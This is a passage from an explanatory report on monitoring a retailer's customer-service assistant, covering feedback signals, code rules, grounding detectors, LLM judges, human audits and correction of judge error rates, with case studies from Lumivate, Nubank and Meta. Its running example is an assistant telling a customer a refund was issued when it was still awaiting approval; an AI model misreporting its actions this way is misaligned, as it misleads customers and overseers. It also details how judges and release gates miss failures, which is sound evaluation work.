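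Few people give explicit feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found ratings for 537 of 8,880 customer-care sessions (about 6%) at a consumer-goods company. If customers rated 2% to 6% of conversations, the retailer would have 2,000 to 6,000 rated conversations a week. That is a respectable sample size, but the retailer wouldn't know each customer's chance of responding, so it couldn't weight the conversations as Pinterest does.

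There is little evidence on which users give feedback. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) reports that satisfied and dissatisfied users press a feedback button more often than neutral ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about 76% of ratings on Anthropic's Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73% a month later. It warns against comparing rates in this self-selected group with rates in general traffic, but considers trends within the group informative.

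Hong and Potteiger had GPT-4.1 estimate each customer's satisfaction from the transcript, including customers who left no rating. The estimates averaged 3.62 out of 5 for customers who left a rating and 2.91 for those who did not. If these estimates are right, the company's survey made its service look considerably better than it was. I trust the direction of the gap more than its size, because Hong and Potteiger could check the estimates only for customers who left a rating, used one model and one prompt, and work for a company whose product produced the estimates.

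Survey teams can partly correct for uneven response rates. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes reweighting respondents to resemble the whole user population. The retailer could do this for characteristics it knows about every customer, such as country or order size. Reweighting would not remove the bias if happy customers in every country were more likely to answer than unhappy ones.

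Ratings are also weak evidence of whether the assistant did its job. Hong and Potteiger read 83 sessions in which the customer's rating and the model's estimate differed by at least two points. In 29 of them, the customer gave credit for a polite process or a clean handover even though the problem was unsolved. One customer whose delivery was missing a large bag of the product gave five out of five after the assistant took down the details. The customer with the broken kettle would have even more reason to give a high rating, because they would believe the refund was on its way.

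People who read the transcript afterwards also often disagree with the customer about how the conversation went. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators rated conversations with an assistant for recipes and home projects. They agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the users' own ratings 61% of the time. Across 5,000 rated conversations, no single feature correlated strongly with the rating.

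Implicit feedback covers more conversations. When Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, it labeled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, more than 13 times the coverage of the thumbs ratings. Its labels matched human labels 75% of the time overall and 85% for negative messages. Negative conversations were also longer, at about 10 turns against 4 for neutral ones, which gives some support for using length as a signal. However, a third of conversations had only one user message, so there was no follow-up to classify. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback as useful for understanding users but noisy as a signal for training models.

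Abandonment is harder to interpret. A customer who closes the chat may have given up or got what they came for, and after a false refund message both cases look the same. Complaints arrive later but are much more useful. When the customer writes three weeks afterwards to ask where the $40 is, the retailer can use the order number to find the original trace, if it has kept it. It should probably examine every conversation behind a complaint. But complaints are a poor measure of how often failures happen. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

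### Spotting new kinds of traffic

All of these methods work better if the retailer knows what its customers are asking about, and their questions change over time. A product recall might bring hundreds of safety questions that nobody wrote instructions for. To detect such changes, software can convert each conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups conversations whose numbers are close, and a person or a model reads a few from each group and names the group.

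To detect change, the retailer should keep last month's groups fixed and count how many new conversations fall into each and how many fit none. If it reclustered every week, the boundaries would move and the counts would not be comparable. According to hamel.dev, the result depends on the chosen features and clustering method, so someone should read the conversations in a sudden new group before acting on it. The retailer can also use the groups as strata and send a few conversations from each to the judge. Splunk offers a related feature that searches an agent's traces on request, groups what it finds, and separates new patterns from recurring ones.

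Clustering by topic won't find a failure that looks like ordinary business. It could put a dozen conversations about a new scam in a large group about payments, where no one would notice them. It would group the kettle conversation with those of customers who received their refunds for damaged goods, because the wording is almost the same. Even if the software included the tool results, the note about a manager's approval would barely change the embedding, because it is only a few words in a long text.

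## Writing the automatic checks

A clustering program can't distinguish the kettle conversation from an ordinary refund conversation, so the retailer needs a check for that failure. The check can be a code rule, a detector that compares replies with their sources, or an LLM judge with written instructions. The cheapest one that can detect the failure is usually the best choice.

| Check | Reads | Outputs | Failures it can express |
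| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code rule | Fields of the trace, exact wording, database entries | Pass or fail | Crashes, malformed output, forbidden tool arguments, steps in the wrong order, amounts that don't match |
| Grounding detector | A reply and the documents or tool results behind it | A probability, or the unsupported words | Statements that the sources contradict or don't support |
| LLM judge | Whatever text the deployer sends with the criteria | A label or score, usually with a reason | Anything that someone can describe and that the text contains evidence of |

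*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives rough figures from earlier studies for the cost of checking 1,000 items: about one cent with exact matching, $10 to $50 with an LLM judge, and more than $1,000 with human review. At current prices, judging 1,000 of the retailer's conversations costs $0.65 to $65.

### Code rules

A code rule works when a programmer can state the condition exactly. For tool calls, hamel.dev recommends separate checks on the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the state of the system afterwards. The retailer could fail any trace in which the refund exceeds the price in the order database, the order belongs to another customer, or no identity check comes before the refund. The last rule catches a breach of procedure that doesn't show in the final message. The retailer doesn't need human labels for any of these rules. It can test each one on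 a few traces that should pass and a few that should fail.

Rules are much worse at checking free text. A rule that searches for "refund has been issued" would miss "the $40 is on its way back to your card" and would wrongly flag "I can't confirm that your refund has been issued". Adding phrases helps, but there are more ways to announce a refund than anyone will list.

Where a rule is possible, though, an LLM judge may be less accurate as well as more expensive. In *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on individual criteria, GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about order or sequence. GPT-4o is an old model, but all four judges in that analysis had trouble with the structure of a text. The benchmark's error analysis suggests that rules may suit such checks better. Rules are also cheap enough to run after every change to a prompt. When Commey added generic guidance to the prompt of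 a small model, Qwen 2.5, the model passed 9 of 30 document-based test cases, down from 26.

### Grounding detectors

A grounding detector looks for statements that the source material doesn't support. If a reply promised an unsupported 60-day return window, a good detector would mark the "60". The detector can't identify other kinds of failure, so it would pass a reply that accurately repeats an out-of-date policy, or a refund issued without an identity check.

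For the kettle conversation, the result depends on which sources the detector receives. The returns policy does not show whether this refund went through, so a detector with only the policy would have to flag every refund message or none. If it also received the refund tool's result, it could find the contradiction between "awaiting manager's approval" and "has been issued".

Recent accuracy figures vary widely. Those in the table come from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound answers that the detector passes. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flags that are correct.

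| Detector | Test material | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with a written instruction | The study's own benchmark | 82.5% balanced accuracy | *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written instruction | Answers with naturally occurring errors | F1 0.69 | Chen and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | Answers with naturally occurring errors | F1 0.66 | Chen and colleagues |
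| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | Answers with planted errors | F1 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |
| A 2-billion-parameter model, trained for the task | RAGTruth, a standard set of answers labeled by people | F1 0.82 | Kovács and colleagues |
| The same 2-billion-parameter model | Summaries of tool output with planted errors | F1 0.91 | Kovács and colleagues |

The biggest difference is between planted and natural errors. Chen and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, had people label answers that models wrote normally. No detector they tried reached an F1 of 0.7 on natural errors, in their own data or in two earlier collections. A vendor that advertises 99% accuracy may have measured it on planted errors, so a deployer should check which kind was used before buying.

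The judge with an F1 of 0.69 caught 82% of the faulty answers, but only 60% of the answers it flagged were faulty, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 29%. At that rate, the retailer would get more than 28,000 false alarms a week. The judge's F1 also fell from 0.71 on sources shorter than 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, which is about the length of a two-page returns policy.

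That judge dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, GPT-5 improved slightly, to 83.6%, with document retrieval. When it gave verdicts only where it was most confident, it could cover more than 60% of all cases with an error rate below 4%. The retailer could likewise accept a detector's confident verdicts and send a sample of the other cases to staff.

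Small specialized detectors still compete with large general models. Kovács and colleagues tested how precisely detectors marked the wrong words in summaries of tool output. Their 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.72 F1 on this harder measure, against 0.33 for gpt-oss-120b, a general model 60 times its size. This is encouraging for the kettle case, where the evidence is also a tool's output. But another model inserted the errors in that test, so accuracy would probably be lower on the retailer's real replies.

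The detectors can also be cheap. *FaithLens* (2025) lists a cost of $0.10 for its own 8-billion-parameter detector and $15.30 for GPT-5.2. It also cites a finding that in the original versions of two common benchmarks, 9.1% of examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled, so a difference of two or three points between detectors may mean very little.

The wording of the question can matter more than that. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a general-purpose classifier, with a generic question and a more targeted one about faithfulness to the source. On RAGTruth, the targeted question raised the chance that Jev would rank a faulty answer above a sound one from 79% to 88%. On two other benchmarks, the best generic and targeted versions were within three percentage points of each other.

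### One judge instruction, written two ways

LLM judges depend even more on wording, because they can look for almost anything. Suppose the retailer starts with this instruction:

> Read the assistant's final reply. Rate its quality from 1 to 5, considering accuracy, helpfulness and tone. Explain your rating.

The kettle reply would probably get a 5, because the judge sees only the final reply, which doesn't show that the refund was still waiting for a manager's approval. Sending the judge the whole trace would help, but it would still have to decide by itself whether an unapproved refund mattered and how many points to deduct. A drop in the average rating from 4.6 to 4.5 also wouldn't show what needed fixing.

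The retailer could instead write the instruction as a set of questions:

> Read the whole conversation, including the tool calls and their results. Answer each question "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". For every "yes", quote the lines that support it.
>
> 1. Did the assistant tell the customer that a refund, cancellation or exchange was complete when no tool result shows this? "Awaiting approval" does not count as complete.
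> 2. Did the assistant change an order or request a refund before verifying the customer's identity?
> 3. Did the assistant go against an earlier request that the customer had not withdrawn?
> 4. Did the assistant act on a different order from the one the customer meant?
> 5. Did the assistant state a return rule that differs from the policy text it retrieved?

The first question covers both versions of the kettle case. The third covers the forgotten request for store credit, which a judge reading only the last reply could not detect. An engineer can also use a "yes" to decide where to start. The "cannot tell" answer is useful when a trace lacks the evidence. If the retailer stopped storing refund results, the number of "cannot tell" answers to the first question would rise sharply, whereas a judge limited to "yes" or "no" would guess. The trace cannot show whether the money arrived, so checking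 that requires the payment records.

hamel.dev prefers pass-or-fail answers for a further reason. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle to avoid a decision, so ratings are less consistent and it takes a larger sample to detect a change. If managers want one number, the retailer can report the share of conversations that pass every check.

Current models answer such questions fairly well. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no judgments with human labels. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, about the same as human labelers. On coding-agent records averaging 49,000 tokens, the best model reached 89.4% and the humans 90.5%. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a single LLM judgment agreed with a human reviewer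 on 89.9% of criteria, while two reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%.

The retailer's own questions may not do as well. Even after Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria from their test, the judges had trouble with questions about tool use and rules, which matter most to the retailer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 72.1% on tool use. In another example, the judge had to decide whether a coding assistant had kept its hidden instructions out of its messages to the user. The assistant had refused to paste a secret key but had named the hidden rule that forbade it. The judge passed the assistant for refusing, even though naming the rule had revealed part of the hidden instructions.

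Putting all five questions in one instruction saves money but can reduce accuracy, according to Peng and colleagues. The advice on hamel.dev is to use a separate judge for each failure and send it only the parts of the trace it needs, since irrelevant text can make a judge worse. The judge for the fifth question needs only the policy text and the assistant's replies, but the judge for the third needs every message. Five judges reading every conversation in full would cost about $325 a week with the cheapest model. The retailer could also replace the second question with a code rule that checks the order of the steps.

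### An ordering agent whose gate ignored the judge

Good questions are useful only if someone acts on the answers. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat, built by their company, Lumivate. The agent was deployed, but the conversations they studied came from an automated driver acting as the customer. The driver placed orders with a Singapore coffee brand in English and Chinese, sending five to nine messages per conversation. Its conversations covered 34 types of scenario, such as large group orders and cancellations.

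An LLM judge marked each conversation pass or fail in three categories: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalization. It could also note suspected bugs. A separate release gate produced the verdict that could block the agent. Reviewers read the full transcripts and tool calls to find what the system missed.

In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate had captured two of them (22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%). In another batch, of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had not failed any of the conversations. The numbering of the conversations suggests that the first batch is part of the second. If so, the two results are not independent, and it is unclear how the gate captured any problems in the first batch.

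Most of the serious problems involved several turns. In one scenario, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a newly discovered dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before placing the order. The judge's only label for cases like this was brand voice.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the judge's notes on a set of 220 conversations. The judge had written a note for 125 of them. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with order confirmation or the state of the cart, but the judge had filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate passed all 220 conversations because it did not use the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate had failed 121, all because the agent returned no response.

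The gate was wired incorrectly and ignored the judge's output, so even a perfect judge would have produced the same result of none out of 23. The result therefore doesn't show that LLM judges are poor at finding defects. The misfiled notes are evidence of a gap in the rubric, which had no category for 15 of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across all batches. Those 15 concerned the state of the order, safeguards such as the confirmation step, recovery from a misunderstanding, or safety. A manager reading the scores would have concluded instead that the agent had the wrong tone.

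The study is weaker evidence about how well the judge worked. Zhang and colleagues argue that it often detected the defects, but they sorted its notes with a keyword program and do not report how many were correct. Two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, and between them they flagged 16, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets are comparable, many of the notes were probably false alarms. A gate that failed every conversation with a note would block more than half of the conversations.

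The study also covers only one firm, one brand and one judge, and a single analyst established the 23 defects. The driver produced an unusually large share of difficult multi-turn cases, so the gate would probably have caught a larger share of the problems in ordinary traffic. The missing categories and the disconnected gate are easier to verify because they are facts about how the firm built its system, but the study can't show how common they are elsewhere. Any deployer can check its own gate in a few minutes by giving it a conversation with failing scores.

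### A bank that connected its checks to releases

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, tests new versions of a support agent with automatic checks, which are narrow yes-or-no questions about a particular task. A new version has to match or improve on the current version's results before the bank tries it on a small share of customers, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026).

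One of them tests whether the agent collected enough of the delivery address for a replacement card. The first, roughly 12-line instruction led the judge to fail conversations in which nobody needed a new card or the customer had already confirmed the address on file. Three operations analysts labeled examples and explained their decisions, and an optimization program rewrote the instruction so that the judge's decisions would better match theirs. The new version has about 80 lines and a fixed order of steps. The judge first decides whether the customer needs a new card, then whether the bank will deliver a physical one, then whether it is going to the address on file. The judge examines what the agent asked for only if the address is new.

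| Check | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | First instruction | Rewritten instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address collection | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Handling of card replacement | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Use of delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The first address check was worse than no judge, which is a good reason to test an instruction before relying on it. The improvement after rewriting is less certain than it looks, because the test set contained only about 27 conversations (30% of 90 examples), and the rewritten check got only three more right than a program that always gave the same answer. The check on delivery data was still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

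Even so, the checks seem to have been useful for choosing between versions. Gupta and colleagues compared ten variants of the card agent with the bank's older system on live traffic, and variants that failed fewer checks tended to get higher ratings from customers. The agent's net promoter score, which is based on whether customers would recommend the service, was 37 points higher than the older system's, and the share of customers who resolved their problem without staff was 29 percentage points higher. Lumivate's study has no comparable result because its customers were simulated.

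The correlation doesn't show that the checks measured the causes of satisfaction. Later versions of the card agent also gained abilities, such as ordering a replacement card, that could have improved both numbers. The relationship was looser for Nubank's other agents. The debt agent's score rose by 40 points while its failures on the checks fell by only 3.5 points. The credit-limit agent's score rose by only 4.5 points, although its failures on two checks fell by 15 and 11 points. Ratings also can't validate a check for false refund messages, since customers who believe them are satisfied.

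### Whether more categories would help

Zhang and colleagues propose adding categories for order state, safeguards, recovery and safety, and making a failure in any of them fail the gate. They have not tested either change. New categories would almost certainly give the 113 misfiled notes better labels. But the authors predict that categories alone would help the judge catch few of the multi-turn problems it misses, and that the judge would also need a record of how the cart and the open order changed from one turn to the next.

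Even a longer list can't catch problems that its criteria don't cover. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for judging reviews of legal and company-acquisition documents, then compared them with lists by senior professionals. The full pool of suggestions covered 88% of the professionals' criteria. When a program cut the pool to the 60 highest-ranked suggestions, coverage fell to 35%. Most of the missing criteria were in the full pool, but the program favored suggestions that resembled many others, which made rare but important ones less likely to be selected.

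The study used only four test tasks and relied on a model to decide which criteria matched, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Searching the documents in a new way, such as following one company's name through every file, added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more suggestions in the same way added at most 1.5. The retailer would probably gain more by drawing questions from complaints, tool logs and the written refund procedure than by having a model brainstorm a longer list from one prompt.

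The retailer can't keep every question, because each one adds false alarms. Suppose each question wrongly flags 2% of sound conversations, and the errors are independent. With *q* questions, the chance that a sound conversation gets at least one flag is then 1 − 0.98^*q*, which is 10% for five questions, 33% for 20 and 70% for 60. Five questions would flag nearly 10,000 sound conversations each week, and reading them at two minutes each would take about 320 hours.

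One partial remedy is to end the instruction with an open question, such as "Did anything else go wrong for the customer?" Lumivate's judge could already report other problems in its free-text notes, but nothing in the release process used them. Someone has to read the answers and decide which problems deserve their own question. If the answers kept mentioning discount codes that don't exist, an engineer could write a rule that looks up every code in the database instead of giving the judge a sixth question. hamel.dev adds that reviewers should read some conversations without a checklist, because people who concentrate on listed items overlook other problems, and because their idea of a good conversation changes as they read.

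## Measuring how often the scores are right

LLM judges make mistakes, so before relying on one, the retailer should have people answer the judge's questions about a sample of the same conversations. An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the whole week, including those the judge passed.
2. Give each one to a reviewer who has the judge's criteria and the full trace, including tool results, but can't see the judge's verdict.
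3. Send each disagreement to a more experienced reviewer, who decides the final label.
4. Compare the final labels with the judge's verdicts.

Reviewers work blind because seeing another verdict tends to influence their own. In the third step, nobody rechecks conversations that both the judge and the reviewer passed, so the experienced reviewer should read some of those too. Even then, if the trace lacked the result of the refund call, everyone might pass the kettle conversation, and the audit would count that verdict as correct.

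Suppose the dashboard shows that a judge flags 2% of conversations, and the retailer audits 2,100 of them, which takes about 70 hours.

| Final label | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 22 | 78 | 100 |
| Sound | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| Total | 42 | 2,058 | 2,100 |

The judge flagged 22 of the 100 failures, so its recall is 0.22. It also flagged 20 of the 2,000 sound conversations, so its false-positive rate is 0.01. The net detection rate is the difference, 0.21.

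Reading only the conversations the judge flagged would save time and show that about half of the flags are correct, but it would miss all 78 failures that the judge passed.

### High agreement with a poor judge

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 2,002 of the 2,100 conversations, or 95.3%, but a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewers 95.2% of the time. When failures are rare, nearly all of the agreement comes from conversations without failures, so a judge can miss most failures and lower the agreement rate only slightly.

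Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found this pattern in 14 models that judged comments on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones. Newer models may do better, and a bad hint about code is harder to find than a false refund message. But judges also tended to miss faults in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human rights, where three of the four had more missed violations than false alarms.

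Some verdicts may also be missing. In *UDHRBench*, the safety filter of Fanar, an Arabic-language model, refused to judge a disproportionate number of the bad answers. About 9.7% of the outputs that Jain and colleagues collected had no usable label because fields were missing or didn't match. The retailer should count missing verdicts separately, since treating them as passes could hide some of the worst conversations.

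One common remedy is Cohen's κ (kappa), which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The retailer's judge and reviewers agree 95.3% of the time, but given how often each says "failure", they would agree 93.4% of the time by chance. κ is therefore only 0.29, which is a better warning than the raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) recommend reporting both figures in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than κ for every judge. Chance probably explains only part of that gap. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, the best judge's 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77, but the study reports 0.51. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called a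 tie, while κ probably includes them.

κ also changes with the prevalence of failures. If only 1% of the retailer's conversations failed, the same judge's κ would drop to 0.19, although the judge had not become any worse. The net detection rate would still be 0.21, because recall depends only on failures and the false-positive rate only on sound conversations. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by this measure, which statisticians know as Youden's J, partly for that reason.

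### From the dashboard to the true rate

The net detection rate also links the dashboard to the true failure rate. Let *p* be the prevalence of failures, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Correct flags make up *rp* of all conversations and false alarms make up *f*(1 − *p*), so:

observed rate = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*p*

In words, the observed rate is the false-positive rate plus the net detection rate times the prevalence. Solving for the prevalence gives:

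*p* = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on medical screening tests, which have the same problem.

The retailer's corrected rate is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8%. The judge flags 2,000 conversations a week, but about 4,760 contain a failure, and the judge does not flag about 3,700 of those.

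The dashboard also understates any change in the failure rate. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises the true rate by 2 percentage points, or 2,000 more failures a week. The dashboard would rise by only 0.21 × 2 = 0.42 points, to 2.42%. That rise is well outside the usual weekly noise if the judge scores every conversation, but if it scores a random 2%, chance alone often moves the dashboard that much from one week to the next.

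| Dashboard shows | Corrected failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2.42% | 6.8% |
| 2.00% | 4.8% |
| 1.20% | 1.0% |
| 1.00% | 0% |
| 0.80% | −1.0% |

The correction fails in the last two rows, where the observed rate is at or below the false-positive rate. A failure rate can't be negative, so either chance has lowered the number of flags or the judge's error rates have changed since the audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, and set negative estimates to zero. The retailer should not report such a zero as an absence of failures, because it means only that the judge can't distinguish the rate from zero. If a check flags nothing, as with the disconnected gate that Zhang and colleagues studied, no correction can recover the true rate.

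Small errors in the false-positive rate matter a lot when failures are rare. If the retailer's true false-positive rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.4%, half the earlier estimate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of items break the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They also warn against measuring error rates on whichever labeled examples are easiest to get, because a judge may make more mistakes on the items that count most in the estimate. The retailer could make this mistake by auditing only conversations that led to complaints.

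### How much a small audit can establish

The audit gives only estimates of recall and the false-positive rate, so the corrected rate is uncertain even if the judge scores all the traffic. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a formula for this uncertainty, along with code. Let *o* be the observed rate among *n* conversations that the judge scored, and suppose the audit contains *a* failures and *b* sound conversations. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately:

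[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*b* + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*a*] ÷ (*r* − *f*)²

Scoring more conversations shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the size of the audit. A poor judge increases all three, because the formula divides by the square of the net detection rate. The next table shows the results of the full method, which includes small adjustments to the formula, for the retailer's audit and for an audit of 200 conversations.

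| | 200 audited | 2,100 audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures, and how many the judge flagged | 10, of which 2 | 100, of which 22 |
| Sound conversations, and how many it flagged | 190, of which 2 | 2,000, of which 20 |
| 95% interval for the true rate, from the corrected dashboard | 0% to 9.7% | 1.9% to 7.1% |
| 95% interval for the true rate, from people's labels alone | 2.7% to 9.0% | 3.9% to 5.8% |

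The last row shows that the reviewers found failures in 100 of 2,100 random conversations. That fraction is a more precise estimate than the corrected dashboard figure. Lee and colleagues work out the conditions under which a judge improves on human labels alone, and this judge is far from meeting them. A judge with a recall of 0.90 and the same false-positive rate would give an interval about a third narrower than the one from human labels alone.

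Real judges fall on both sides of that line. Lee and colleagues measured seven judges against it using Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of answers. None did better than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini did better than human labels alone. Correction was still much better than using raw scores. In their simulations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas intervals based on raw scores almost never did, except for a few true values.

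PPI++ is a sensible compromise that starts from the human labels. It takes the failure rate that reviewers found and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate in all traffic and its flag rate in the audited sample, using a smaller fraction when the judge is weaker. For the retailer's judge, this would narrow the confidence interval by about 5%. The retailer should rely on the human reviewers for its failure rate, though a judge this poor can still find examples for engineers to study.

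The corrected dashboard's one advantage is that the retailer can reuse the audit in later weeks without labeling more conversations. Lee and colleagues show that this works when the failure rate changes, as long as recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

That condition can fail when the application switches models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's net detection rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded the true difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. If the retailer moves its assistant to another model, it should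 label some of the new model's conversations before comparing the two.

### What Meta found when it audited its judges

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026), written by two Meta employees, gives the fullest account of such audits in a working business. Its data cover two and a half years and several agents that answer customers on behalf of merchants, using each merchant's catalog, prices and written procedures.

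Meta's system has a separate judge for each kind of problem, such as invented facts, wrong actions, skipped procedures and missing data. Each judge gives a yes-or-no verdict with its reasons, and all of them take their facts from the same versioned store. Explicit rules then combine the verdicts to put every conversation into one of seven end states, which include full resolution, partial resolution and various kinds of failure. For example, a conversation has a model failure if any of the judges for model failures finds a problem. Because the rules are separate from the judges, Meta can redefine a metric without rewriting a judge's instructions, but a change to the rules can also change the reported rate when the conversations are the same.

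The rules distinguish model failures, where the agent had the information it needed and still got the answer wrong, from knowledge failures, where the merchant never supplied the information. Different people have to fix them, since Meta can improve the agent but can only ask the merchant for a missing price list. In the kettle case, leaving out the approval note was a model failure. It would have been a knowledge failure if the payment system had never sent the note.

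For the audits, a reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the reviewer and the judge disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Top annotators check a sample of those decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them. This puts the best people on the hardest cases, but a persuasive explanation from the judge could sway the second reviewer.

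Meta first compared the judge panel with audited labels from live traffic after the panel had been in production for more than a year. By then, reviewers already found it useful as an assistant. The table gives the net detection rates.

| Audit | Model failures | Knowledge failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
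| People assisted by the judge, at the last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

A rate of −0.022 means the panel reported a model failure slightly less often in conversations that had one than in those that didn't. So for more than a year, its verdicts on model failures may have carried no information. Correcting them would not have helped, because that would have meant dividing by a number close to zero.

According to Luo and Gao, every measure of the individual components had looked acceptable, and the people working with the judges had been making up for the weakness. The rules for combining verdicts may also have contributed, because when any one flag counts as a failure, false alarms add up across judges as they do across a long list of questions. A deployer should therefore audit the number on the dashboard as well as the judges that produce it.

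The later improvement is substantial. At a net detection rate of 0.550, a true rise of 2 points would raise the dashboard figure by 1.1 points. But the cause of the improvement is hard to identify, because Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit samples over the same months. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals for the comparison between judges and people, so the panel's lead over assisted people on knowledge failures could be real or due to chance. A real lead would be plausible, since checking a reply against a long price list suits a machine.

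The improvement also stopped. Luo and Gao plot daily readings for one agent over four and a half months, during which the judge's net detection rate rose by between 0.17 and 0.55 on four measures. The readings then stayed flat for ten weeks, except that the rate for knowledge failures lost about two fifths of its gain. After that, the reviewers' labels matched the audit labels on every measure. Luo and Gao describe the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

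The audit labels could also be wrong, and Meta's experts changed some of them while reviewing disagreements. On one product, reviewers caught only 24% of knowledge failures before an investigation helped raise this to 81%. Combining people and judges seems to work better than using either alone. In a separate comparison of whether one agent had completed its task, the judge was right 75.6% of the time, people 67.9%, and people assisted by the judge 82.1%. A second agent showed a similar gain, but neither result has confidence intervals.

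Disagreement among reviewers can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that judges often seem to match or beat people when both are compared with a pooled label from several raters. One likely reason is that pooling cancels out some individual mistakes, which makes the pooled label easier to agree with than any one person's label. In a matched comparison, people did better than judges overall on all three of the paper's benchmarks. The retailer can make a fair comparison by setting aside one reviewer's labels and checking how well that reviewer and the judge each agree with the other reviewers.

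### Biases in the judges

Audits measure a judge's average error rates, but some errors follow a pattern. Position bias, for example, is a tendency to pick the first of two answers, or the second, because of its position. It matters when the retailer uses a judge to compare replies from two versions of the assistant, but it doesn't affect a judge that evaluates one conversation at a time.

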